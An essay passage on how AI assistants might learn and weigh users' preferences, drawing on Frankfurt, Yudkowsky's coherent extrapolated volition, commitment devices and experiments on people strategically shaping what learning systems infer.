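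Serving a reflective self can also go wrong in a way that better information wouldn't prevent. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that served the ambition would coax him into becoming a poet and keep him at it while he was miserable. If his reflective self shared the ambition, an AI that served that self would do the same.

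### Wanting to want something

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to identify the desires that a person endorses. As *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) explains, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. For example, someone may want a cigarette and also want not to want one.

Frankfurt was especially interested in second-order volitions, where people want a particular desire to be the one they act on. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare contrasts two addicts, both of whom want the drug and also want to refrain. The unwilling addict wants the second desire to win, while the other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which one does. An assistant that watched them both take the drug would learn the same thing about each, although only the unwilling addict would be grateful if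 it hid the drug.

The distinction gives an awkward result in Ana's case. She thought carefully about whether she wanted to love family history, while the neighbour who took it up by accident may never have done so. Ana wanted to want the records, and she wanted that desire to determine how she spent her evenings, because the assistant would otherwise have seen no sign of it. By Frankfurt's standard, her passion counts as more her own than the neighbour's does.

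One could reply that Ana wanted the desire only for what it would bring. *Frankfurt's Theory* describes a psychologist who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for drugs so that she can understand her patients, without wanting to take any. A colleague who gave her the drug would have misunderstood her. But the psychologist doesn't want to act on the craving, whereas Ana did want the records to fill her evenings. Ana would also keep the passion now even without the extra hours, so second-order desires don't distinguish her from an honest enthusiast.

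### What Fred would have wanted

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, goes further and asks what people would want after they had learned and matured. He proposes this as the starting design for a superintelligent AI that acts for all of humanity.

Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew what the boxes held. The full proposal extends this idea from a single choice to a person's whole character. The AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act where the predicted wishes agreed.

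In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, but he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of his volition. The same procedure would drop Ana's hobby if she hoped to become someone who doesn't scheme and giving up scheming would end her interest in the records. If she is comfortable with scheming, she has no such wish for the procedure to use.

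Yudkowsky describes three ways a prediction of what someone would want on reflection can be shaky. Spread means the prediction could come out several ways, and muddle means the person's wishes contradict one another. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. In his view, an AI should need more confidence to act on a prediction than to treat it as a warning. Our distant descendants might adore cheesecake for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thinks that wouldn't justify making us eat it, but it might justify stopping us from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

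Yudkowsky also wanted a design that would give people no reason to fight over it. If an AI served whoever programmed it, everyone would have to race to be first or try to stop the others. To avoid this, he asks what advice you would give a programmer whose values you detest, if you could not tell them to favour you by name. He imagines careful Islamist terrorists and an atheist advising each other. Neither side can expect the other to adopt its creed, so each would advise the other to look beyond present convictions to what everyone would want on reflection. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether cautious rivals would then have anything left to fight over.

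Removing names prevents only the crudest kind of favouritism. Ana could still recommend that the assistant give more time to people with long-standing archival projects, which would favour her without naming her. Yudkowsky's proposal also lets a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so people who expected their passions to survive the extrapolation would gain by making them as strong and settled as possible before it began. He later reclassified this weighting as a possible rule for living under the AI, not necessarily part of the starting design, partly because requiring compromise from the outset could make the design too hard to improve.

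### Choosing who to become

Even perfect information may not determine what a reflective person would want. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model people who choose the worldview from which they judge their own lives. When they consider a new worldview, they look at the life it would lead to from two positions, the worldview they hold now and the one they would hold then. In symbols,

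value of changing = (1 − λ) × (how the new life looks from the new worldview) + λ × (how it looks from the present one)

The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1. At 1, people judge every possible future by their present standards, while at 0 they care only about how satisfied their future self will be. Bernheim and colleagues use the term "mindset flexibility" for the willingness to give the future worldview more weight.

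Take the parish map that Ana could buy for 8 credits, at a loss of 3 by her present worldview and a gain of 2 by the one she would cultivate. The value of changing is therefore

(1 − λ) × 2 + λ × (−3) = 2 − 5λ

If Ana stays as she is, she doesn't buy the map, and the value is zero. Changing is worth +1 if λ is 0.2, so she takes up the hobby, and −1 if λ is 0.6, so she doesn't. Her choice flips at 0.4. Both versions of Ana know exactly what the map costs and how much they would come to love it, so learning more facts would not make them agree.

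An assistant could accept whatever λ Ana has, because it is her own way of weighing her two selves. But people with a low λ gain the most from cultivating wants, since they don't mind becoming someone else. An assistant that deferred to λ would approve of their changes and disapprove of the same changes in people more attached to who they are.

Worldviews can also shift by degrees. Suppose Ana spends each evening either on her research or on the records, and rates the evenings like this:

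| | Research evening | Records evening |
|---|---|---|
| **Research-first worldview** | 4 | 1 |
| **Family-first worldview** | 6 | 9 |

She starts with the research-first worldview and a λ of 0.7. Converting fully in one step would be worth 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.4, which is less than the 4 she has, so she refuses. But she could move halfway, to a mixed worldview that rates either kind of evening at 5, and continue her research. That is worth 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.3, which is more than 4, so she accepts. From there, completing the conversion is worth 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.2, which is more than 5, so she accepts again.

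This Ana looks only one step ahead. In the appendix to their paper, Bernheim and colleagues prove that people who foresee every later step can also end up fully converted. The case they analyse has two possible actions and two worldviews, which people can mix. One worldview makes its holder happier whichever action they take. Everyone who gives the future worldview any weight eventually adopts the happier one, though some take many stages to get there.

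An assistant that asked Ana to approve each change in her outlook would therefore get a sincere yes every time, but could still turn her into someone the original Ana would have rejected. Moral progress can happen in the same way. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including some opponents of slavery who would have been repelled by interracial marriage. He considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted future and approve or reject it before the AI starts. But the judge might reject a good future because it was unfamiliar.

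### Ulysses and the bargainer

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He had his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and ignore him if he begged for release. In the 1970s, Jon Elster used the story as the starting point for a theory of imperfect rationality, which describes people who know they will be weak and plan for it.

Schelling extended his idea of commitment from bargaining to self-control. According to Fontaine, he joined an American committee on substance abuse in 1976, after repeatedly trying to quit smoking, and spent several years trying to persuade the other members that people could use commitment on themselves. In Schelling's account, people often behave as though two selves took turns being in charge. The self that wants to quit smoking can win by going on holiday deep in the wilds without cigarettes, just as a bargainer wins by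 making it impossible to concede.

Ana uses the same device against someone else when she locks her account. She gave her friend the password to make Ben accept four hours, though she could have done the same to stop herself from working after midnight. The assistant can tell these uses apart by asking whether the person would still want the restriction if nobody else reacted to it. The smoker would still leave the cigarettes at home. Ana would have no reason to keep the lock, because if her share were fixed at six hours, a lock that rejected anything below eight could only lose her the six.

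This gives the assistant a reason to honour the midnight lock and refuse to reward the other one. The assistant has to be more careful when the self who made a commitment and the self who wants out of it both have good reasons. Some people with bipolar disorder write directives while they are well, asking doctors to treat them during a future manic episode even if they refuse at the time. The case for following such a directive is strong because the author has usually been through an episode before and, once this one ends, will be able to say whether the doctors did right. The case is weaker if the author had never been ill before writing it, or if clinicians can't tell an episode from an ordinary change of mind.

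Alice's instruction about fast food is a contract of the same kind, except that nothing guarantees she will return to her earlier view. She may be giving in to a craving, or she may have decided that she worries too much about food. The assistant could ask her to repeat the request in two days. Most cravings would have passed by then, and if she has really changed her mind, she has lost two days. Fontaine mentions another remedy, from the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s, which is to plan for one's future disobedience. For Alice, that might mean a diet that includes a burger every Friday.

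People can also present a bargaining lock as self-protection. Ana might say that she overworks whenever she gets fewer than eight hours of help, and that the lock protects her from this habit. She may be right, but the assistant could accept her claim and still protect her within her own six-hour share, for instance by turning down midnight requests and spending the six hours on whatever tires her most. People who want protection from their own impulses can usually get it without taking anything from others.

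### Steering past temptation

Besides binding themselves, people can try to train the systems around them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who opens a music service while working and wants calm music. She also loves a singer whose songs distract her. Her deliberate side, which psychologists call system 2, decides whether to press play. Her impulsive side, system 1, determines how long she listens. The service tries to maximise listening time.

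Suppose her sessions with the singer last 60 minutes on average and her calm ones 30. The service then gets at least as much listening time by offering the singer as by offering calm music, unless she refuses the singer more than half the time. Each refusal loses her something, because on reflection she values a session with the singer at 8 and a calm one at 10.

Assume too that most other users prefer the singer, so the service begins by guessing that she does as well. If she accepts, she gets 8 now and 8 every time after that. If she refuses, she gets nothing now, but the refusal shows what kind of user she is, and she gets 10 every time from then on. Refusing is better if she values each session at more than 80% of the one before it, which amounts to looking more than five sessions ahead. In general, she must look further ahead than

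10 / (10 − 8) = (value of the better option) / (difference between the two)

If the singer were worth 9 to her, she would have to look more than ten sessions ahead. Users who don't look far enough ahead keep accepting the singer and, in Shirali's phrase, end up aligned to the algorithm's objective.

A small button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a nuisance. If pressing it lowers her utility by 0.5, the press identifies her, so she can still enjoy the singer on nearly half of the occasions when the service offers it. The horizon she needs then falls from 5 sessions to 3.25, because she can show what she wants without giving up the singer entirely.

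Her refusals are fully strategic, because she turns down something she would enjoy in order to change what the service infers. They also show which of her desires she wants to be moved by. To serve her well, the service has to infer why she refuses. It would conclude that she dislikes the singer if it took her refusals literally, or that she wants the singer if it ignored strategic behaviour and relied on listening times.

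Shirali's results are theorems, not observations of real listeners. They assume that users know what each option is worth to them, that the service knows how each type of user behaves, and that system 2 represents the user's true interests. Pressing the button is informative because a user who prefers the singer has no reason to press it. The button would not help divide the assistant's twelve hours, however, because Ana and Ben would both press it if doing so brought them more of the assistant's time.

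### When the reflective self is a bargainer

The most serious objection to this view is that reflection may make Ana a better strategist. If she knew more, she would know exactly how the assistant divides its time, and thinking for longer would help her exploit this. If she has a low λ and no qualms about Ben, she may approve of the scheme on reflection.

Defenders can answer that the reflective Ana has nobody to outmanoeuvre, so the assistant should ask what she would want if her share were fixed. But she now loves the records for their own sake and would still say she needs 24 hours to do them justice. An assistant that gave more time to people with greater needs would therefore still take two hours from Ben.

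Yudkowsky's version suggests a different answer because it has people reflect together. If Ana had grown up further alongside Ben, she might see the division from his side and be embarrassed by it. Many people would, and an assistant could reasonably give some weight to that. But an imagined conversation between Ana and Ben is also a negotiation, and the more stubborn one may win. If Ana knew that the assistant would simulate such a conversation, she would have a reason to become more stubborn beforehand.

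There are other ways to game the procedure. Any prediction about Ana's reflective self has to start from Ana as she is, so she could spend the winter acquiring a conviction that supports her hobby, such as that people who neglect their ancestors betray them. Further reflection might then strengthen her attachment to the records. If the assistant instead gave her a week to actually reflect, she could influence the result by choosing what to read and whom to talk to.

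The assistant could make this manipulation harder by running its prediction from several starting points, including Ana as she was before the hobby, and acting only where the results agree. This borrows Yudkowsky's caution about spread. The check would catch a conviction that Ana planted last winter, but it would also keep the assistant from acting on some values that people came to hold for good reasons. New parents, for example, care about things that their earlier selves might never have come to care about.

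A simpler safeguard is to let reflection reduce a person's claim on others but never increase it. Ana's reflective self could then give up the extra hours but couldn't win any, so she would have nothing to gain by tampering with it. But the same rule would ignore Ben's reflective judgment that he has been settling for too little. The assistant could instead let reflection raise a claim as far as an equal share and no further. Ben could then recover his six hours and Ana couldn't get eight, though the equal share, rather than reflection, would mostly determine the result.

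Ana may also disagree with the assistant's account of her. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should defer to Fred if he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are poor at predicting one another's considered wishes and too fond of interfering. The essay allows a powerful AI more latitude, since granting a dangerous wish could kill the person who made it. A household assistant that infers Ana's deeper self from her messages and ratings seems closer to the human helper, so it should probably tell her its guess and let her correct it.

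Her corrections will be more trustworthy on some subjects than on others. She has no reason to mislead the assistant about whether she would rather spend her six hours on the records or on her research, so her considered answer is the best guide it could have. But she has a strong incentive to say that her reflective self deserves more than six hours, so her answer to that question is less trustworthy.

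## Do people perform for systems that learn from them?

Ana has a strong incentive to overstate what she deserves, but people don't always follow their incentives. Some turn down money to punish an unfair offer, and others lie when the truth would have earned them more. How carefully an assistant needs to guard against Ana depends partly on how people behave when they know a system is learning from them. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to test this, mostly with small sums of money and music.

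### Turning down money to teach an AI

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

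In the first experiment, 213 people each responded online to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session. A picture of a webcam and a caption reminded them of this in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

People who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the offers of $3 or less than the other participants did, a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations as estimated from the test statistics. The two groups treated offers of $4 or more alike. The shift was therefore towards fairness, and it cost people money because they gave up part of a possible bonus each time they rejected an offer.

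Participants could still have been rejecting unfair offers as an investment, since an AI that learned to make better offers would benefit them in the later session, where the bonus would be three times as large. A second experiment, with 339 recruits, therefore added a group whose AI would face only other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the people who were training an AI for themselves. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, this time by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

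The sums were tiny, however. Each participant received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round. Rejecting $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. Other researchers have found that people accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake, and Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards might have changed their participants' priorities. Several hours of an assistant's time would be worth much more to Ana than 15 cents.

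The reason for the shift is also unclear. People who trained an AI for strangers may have hoped that strangers were doing the same for them. The picture of the webcam may have made participants feel watched, and the control group never saw it.

General hostility to AI is a less likely explanation, because Treiman and colleagues found that their participants treated AI and human proposers alike, and the control group also faced both kinds of proposer. However, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that in all five games it tested, people made choices that lowered payoffs when they played against an AI.

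### Reflex or calculation

The same team ran five more studies, described in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who believed they were training an AI again acted more fairly, whether or not they could benefit from it.

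The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI the first time kept up their changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit, though some people may have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. In either case, telling people that training is over isn't enough to get an undistorted record of their behaviour. If Ana has spent a month marking her requests as urgent to influence what the assistant learned, she may go on doing so after it has stopped learning from her.

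Kool, one of the researchers, doubts that participants felt much of a duty to make AI more ethical. The experiment may only have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. He told Washington University in St. Louis that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this by reversing the AI's role. Across three experiments, participants again responded to offers, but some were now training an AI that would respond to their own or other people's proposals in a later session. This changed what a selfish person should do. Suppose a participant is offered $2 out of $10. Accepting earns $2 now and teaches the AI that $2 is acceptable, so the participant can later offer it $2 and keep $8. Rejecting gives up the $2 and trains a tougher AI to face later.

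Manipulating the AI for selfish ends would therefore have cost participants nothing, and would even have earned them a little money up front, but they still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train AI. The participants might instead have thought it over and decided that they wanted the AI to insist on fairness, which would have led to the same choice.

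Both explanations count against the idea that people will exploit a learner whenever they can. They are less reassuring about Ana and Ben, because people often disagree about what is fair, usually in their own favour. If Ana thinks her work deserves eight hours, the impulse that makes people reject $2 could make her reject six hours. She might then exaggerate, believing that she was only correcting an unfair split.

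### Training a music player

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) studied a setting closer to everyday preference learning. They built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs, and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random throughout, so differences in behaviour could not result from the player adapting to what people did.

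The researchers told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the aim was to learn what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told a third of the participants that the player would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told the rest nothing new.

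The group that heard about likes and dislikes used those buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the group that heard about listening time. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spent nearly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to tell the player more about their tastes.

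Participants in an experiment sometimes do what they think the researchers want. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't explain all their results. The group that was told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons on 3.0 fewer songs than the group that was told nothing new, although its instructions didn't mention those buttons. People who expected recommendations also clicked controls such as pause and rewind 6.9 more times, although nobody had told them the player was tracking those clicks.

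However, the researchers found no strong evidence that knowing what the player tracks mattered more to people who expected recommendations from it, as it should have if people were acting strategically. Learning that the player tracked likes changed behaviour about as much among people who expected no recommendations. This second group may have carried over habits from services such as Spotify, as Cen and colleagues suggest, or they may have been trying to help.

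Extra feedback can be truthful. Someone who presses "like" on every song they enjoy, instead of half of them, gives the player a more accurate picture of their taste. Ana's midnight requests, by contrast, were misleading.

A survey after the experiment provides better evidence of false signals. One participant hated a song by Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping to hear similar bands. Another sometimes withholds a thumbs-up from a song they like so that the same artist won't fill their feed. A third clicks "like" on YouTube videos they don't enjoy, clicks "dislike" on ones they do, and leaves unwanted videos playing in an empty room to stop the site from building a narrow profile of their taste.

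About 47% of participants described doing something strategic on the services they use, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These figures are rough, because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% is an average with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The wording of the question also encouraged people to say yes, because participants were asked whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it, and were given examples of both.

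Both older and younger participants changed their behaviour when they expected recommendations. Those over 35 mainly used the buttons more, while younger ones mainly skipped more songs. Frequent users of music services gave 4.7 more likes and dislikes when they expected recommendations, compared with 1.5 more for infrequent users. Practice or a greater interest in the result could explain this difference.

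No participant in the experiment lost anything when another trained the player well. Like the listener who refuses her favourite singer so that the service will offer calmer music, most participants wanted the system to understand them, or at least serve them, better. To see what people do when one person's gain is another's loss, we need to look at bargaining.

### Lying to each other

Suppose Ana and Ben both want the assistant to do its weekly filing on Sunday, but only Ana has noticed that they agree. She says she would much prefer Saturday, then agrees to Sunday in return for an extra hour of research. In *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, O'Connor and Carnevale (1997) found that participants used this tactic in 28% of negotiations in a laboratory simulation, and that it led to favourable outcomes. Some lied outright, while others hid their pleasure when the other person offered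 what they both wanted.

People did this more often when they cared mainly about their own results, and less often when both sides had realised they wanted the same thing. The 28% comes from a setting that offered an unusually convenient lie, so it isn't a general rate of dishonesty, but it shows that a substantial number of people will misreport a preference to gain from someone else without anyone suggesting it.

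A lie of this kind can even make the victim happier. *The Misrepresentation Game*, by Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, describes a man and a woman dividing three apples and three oranges. Each piece of fruit is worth $5 to him, while an apple is worth $10 to her and an orange is worth nothing. If both are honest, she can take two apples and leave him the rest, so that each gets $20. If she pretends to share his tastes, she can take all three apples, worth $30 to her, and give him the oranges, which looks like an even split at $15 each.

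Gratch and colleagues asked 75 people to imagine negotiating over a basket of fruit and to read a conversation with their partner. Everyone received the same offer. When the partner had lied in this way, 88% accepted it, compared with 58% when the partner had been honest and 56% when the partner had revealed nothing. People also thought the liar's offer was fairer, rating it 3.73 out of 5 against 2.81 for the honest partner's, and trusted the liar no less. The participants were the targets of the lie, so the experiment didn't measure how often people would tell it, but the results suggest that many who did would be neither caught nor resented.

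An assistant that tries to find a fair division from what people tell it is in the man's position. In the token auction, Ben told a milder version of the same lie when he exaggerated how much he valued daytime hours, which Ana wanted most. As a simple defence, Gratch and colleagues suggest offering the reverse deal. A woman who truly liked all fruit equally would be just as content with the oranges. If Ben claims that daytime and overnight hours suit him equally well, the assistant could propose swapping them and see whether he objects.

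People may also be more willing to lie to a machine than to a person. Treiman and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal in which people cheated more when reporting coin tosses to a machine than to a person. That is some reason to expect at least as much dishonesty when an assistant handles the negotiation, although misreporting a coin toss doesn't harm a negotiating partner.

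### Lying when the truth pays better

A strategyproof rule makes lying pointless, but people have to recognise this and act on it. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, had 40 students trade an imaginary item over 50 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each time. Each student knew only what the item was worth to them. The buyer and seller each named a price in secret, and they traded if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's.

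In the ordinary version of this game, the item sells for the average of the two prices. Buyers therefore gain by offering less than the item is worth to them, and sellers by asking for more, which is called shading. Parco and Murphy added a bonus that removed this advantage. With it, a buyer earned the item's value to them minus the seller's price, and a seller earned the buyer's price minus the item's value to them. Suppose the item is worth 80 to a buyer and the seller asks for 60. The buyer earns 20 by offering 60 or more and nothing by offering 59, so shading risks losing the trade without making it more profitable.

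The instructions stated that a person's own price affected their earnings only by determining whether a trade took place. The table compares the students' choices with those of people who played without the bonus.

| | Buyers without bonus | Buyers with bonus | Sellers without bonus | Sellers with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exactly truthful** | 9.7% | 30.9% | 2.5% | 22.2% |
| **Shaded by more than five units** | 67.9% | 44.9% | 81.2% | 40.5% |

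The bonus made people more honest, and so did practice, but over 40% of prices were still clearly shaded. Some of the buyers' shading was harmless to them. The item was never worth more than 100 to a seller, so a buyer who valued it at 150 could safely offer 100 to any seller who asked an honest price. This reasoning did not apply to sellers. The students completed about 89% of the trades that would have benefited both sides.

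Confusion or habit probably explains much of this, but perhaps not all of it. Under the bonus rule, a buyer who shaded and still got the item reduced the seller's earnings without changing the buyer's own. Three buyers shaded whenever it was safe and were truthful whenever it was risky. They may have enjoyed doing better than the sellers. A strategyproof rule, as usually defined, ensures only that a lie won't benefit the liar, so it doesn't protect against someone who wants a rival to have less.

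People also misjudge such rules when much more is at stake. In the United States, medical students rank the hospital programmes where they want to train, and an algorithm matches them with places. Students do best to rank programmes in their true order of preference, because listing a long shot first doesn't hurt their chances at the programmes below it. In *Misunderstanding the Match*, Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020) surveyed 175 students at one medical school, and 140 replied. About 63% said their sense of their own competitiveness would influence their ranking at least moderately. The survey asked what students intended to do, not how they actually ranked programmes.

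Bad advice may contribute to such mistakes. University applicants in New South Wales also rank the degrees they want, and *A field evaluation of a matching mechanism* (Guillen, Kesten and colleagues, 2022) describes the guidance they receive as often confusing and misleading. An assistant that used a strategyproof rule would need to explain the rule well. Even then, it would be unwise to assume that every answer is sincere just because lying couldn't help.

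### Gaming the wrong thing

When manipulation does benefit people, they aren't always good at it. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people to advise a relative applying to college. An AI would score the application, and a chart showed how much weight the AI gave each part. Participants divided ten hours of preparation between two or four parts, such as the CV and the cover letter. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each hour after that by 1.

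When two parts had similar weights, 21 of 27 participants found the best plan, but only 5 of 24 did when one part mattered much more than the other. The best plan there gave the more important part eight hours, and participants gave it about two hours too few on average. With four unequal parts, just one participant in 24 found the best plan. The others gave the most important part about four hours too few on average, and most spent time on a part that should have received none.

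Such mistakes may not matter much to the person making them. Suppose the CV counts for three-quarters of the total and the cover letter for a quarter. Spending eight hours on the CV and two on the letter raises the total by 25 points. Spending six hours on the CV and four on the letter, which is close to what people chose on average, raises it by 23.75 points, or 95% as much.

The mistakes matter to a learner that tries to correct for manipulation. If the assistant assumed that Ana exaggerates as skilfully as the people in economic models, it would subtract the wrong amount, and might penalise her for things she had reported honestly. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that an organisation can do worse with clumsy manipulators than with expert ones, even when it knows about their biases. This can happen when more of the suitable applicants misjudge what they need to do and fall short. The experiment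 was hypothetical, and participants had nothing to gain from a good answer.

### When people act together

A group can influence a large system far more than one person can. Treiman and colleagues recount that Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist remarks, and that the company shut down Tay's account after 16 hours.

Tay shows how quickly coordinated input can take over a learner, but its users were more like saboteurs than like Ana. Drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber are a closer parallel. Ebrahimi and colleagues mention research from 2017 on drivers who coordinated when they logged on and off the app to influence the algorithm that raises fares when cars are scarce. Each driver's signal was false in the same direction, and passengers would have paid for any gain. However, Uber's algorithm responds to supply and demand and doesn't try to learn what drivers want.

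### An experiment with rivals

People adapt to systems that learn from them. They will give up a little money or enjoyment to influence a learner, and some send it signals they know to be false. In the bargaining experiments, people also lied about their preferences to gain at someone else's expense. But none of these studies tests whether people exaggerate to a learner to beat a rival, and none studies RLHF at the scale AI companies use.

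The result may not carry over. Paid annotators may never use the model they help to train, so they may not care how it turns out. Ordinary users who rate a chatbot's answers do have a stake, but they share the model with very many other people. Exaggeration seems more likely in a household or small office, where each person has more influence.

An experiment could recruit people with opposed tastes in answers, such as a preference for short or detailed ones. Everyone would compare pairs of answers and then rely on a chatbot for a week of real work. People in one group would each train a chatbot for themselves alone. People in a second group would each train one that they shared with someone of the opposite taste. A third group would know that the researchers would never use their ratings for training, which would give a baseline for honest ratings.

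Because RLHF infers how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, the researchers could look for exaggeration by repeating similar comparisons. Suppose people in the baseline group who mildly prefer the shorter answer choose it 73% of the time. If those who share a chatbot choose it 95% of the time, they have made a mild preference look strong. If people with a chatbot to themselves also reach 95%, participants are probably just trying to make themselves clear, as many of the music listeners were. Only a further increase among those who share would point to rivalry.

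The researchers would need about 120 independent participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first ultimatum experiment. They would need more if people who share a chatbot influence one another. They could then increase the number of people sharing each chatbot from two to twenty or two thousand. If people exaggerate because they expect to gain from it, they should exaggerate less as each person's influence shrinks. But the ultimatum players gave up money to train an AI they would never encounter, which is some reason to doubt this prediction.

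## Do people come to want what pays, and can a learner tell?

Researchers can look for exaggeration by checking whether what people report differs from what they want, but this won't reveal cultivation, because people who cultivate a preference do want what they report. How much an assistant should worry about cultivation depends on how often people really come to want what it benefits them to want, and on whether the assistant could tell.

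Researchers have mostly studied beliefs, because they can check a belief against the facts and pay people for accuracy. Someone's belief may shift because the new belief helps them get their way, which makes the shift strategic even if they never planned it. The shift may instead be a by-product, as when someone spends a day collecting arguments for one side and forgets how one-sided the search was.

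### Debaters who come to believe their own side

At international debating tournaments, the organisers randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion, and the teams have 15 minutes to prepare. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four tournaments. Just before speaking, the debaters estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true, and accurate answers improved their chance of a cash prize.

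Debaters who had to argue for a motion rated statements that favoured it as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They also rated their side's chances in the other debating rooms about 6 points higher. An hour of hearing the opposing arguments did not clearly narrow either gap, and neither did raising the prize from €5 to €50. The next day, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as right after the debate.

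To see whether debaters' wants changed, the researchers also had them divide up to €10 between a neutral charity and one linked to the motion. Before the debate, the two sides' choices differed by about a tenth of a step on a nine-step scale, which could easily be chance. Afterwards they differed by a fifth of a step, which is still very little but probably wasn't chance. Preparing a case changed what debaters thought was true much more than what they would support with money. But they had only 15 minutes to prepare, while Ana spent months on her hobby.

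Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the same data with different statistical models, and the main results held. They also measured how far debaters' factual beliefs had moved since the start of the tournament. Those arguing for a motion had moved about 9 points towards it, while those arguing against had hardly moved. Schwardmann and colleagues had instead used the adjudicators' beliefs as a neutral benchmark and found similar shifts on both sides.

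Part of the change was a by-product of thinking up arguments. On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. Some of the rest may be strategic, because people who believe what they say are more convincing. In Imperfect Cognitions' *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), Schwardmann and van der Weele describe a laboratory experiment in which people became more confident about their own test results when they learned they could earn money by persuading others they had done well. Greater confidence made them more persuasive. In the tournaments, debaters whose earlier beliefs happened to match their side scored slightly better, but the evidence for this is weak, and the tournament study can't separate the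 two explanations.

A more recent experiment favours the by-product explanation. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 people argue for or against their own position on divisive issues such as abortion law. Part of their reward depended on whether other participants thought they had argued better than their opponent and seemed sincere. People who wrote for the opposite view moved towards it by 0.91 standard deviations, and those who debated in an online chat moved by 0.51. Some of the shift remained two to six weeks later.

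The most convincing performers had not changed their minds the most, which is some evidence against the idea that people changed their minds in order to seem sincere. However, participants reported their positions on a five-point scale and were not rewarded for accuracy, so some may only have wanted to sound consistent with what they had just argued.

Choices people make with their own money come closer to showing that their wants have changed. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Chen and Gesche in which some advisers earned a commission for recommending a particular investment. Those advisers were 17 percentage points more likely than the others to choose it for themselves. Even so, the commission may have changed their beliefs rather than their wants, since they presumably wanted a good return all along and had come to think this investment would provide one.

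### What seems fair to each side

Ana could also sincerely come to believe that she deserves eight hours, without taking up a new hobby.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, paired 98 business students to negotiate over a road accident. One student in each pair played a plaintiff suing the other for $100,000, and both read the same 27 pages of evidence. They then guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded, and were rewarded for guessing well. If they didn't settle within half an hour, the judge's award would apply, and every five minutes of delay added $5,000 to each side's legal fees.

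The plaintiffs' guesses were about $21,800 higher on average than the defendants', and 35% of pairs failed to settle. In another group, where people were asked to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating, the gap was about $4,700 and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. Telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier research, because they expected to find it in their opponent and thought they were immune.

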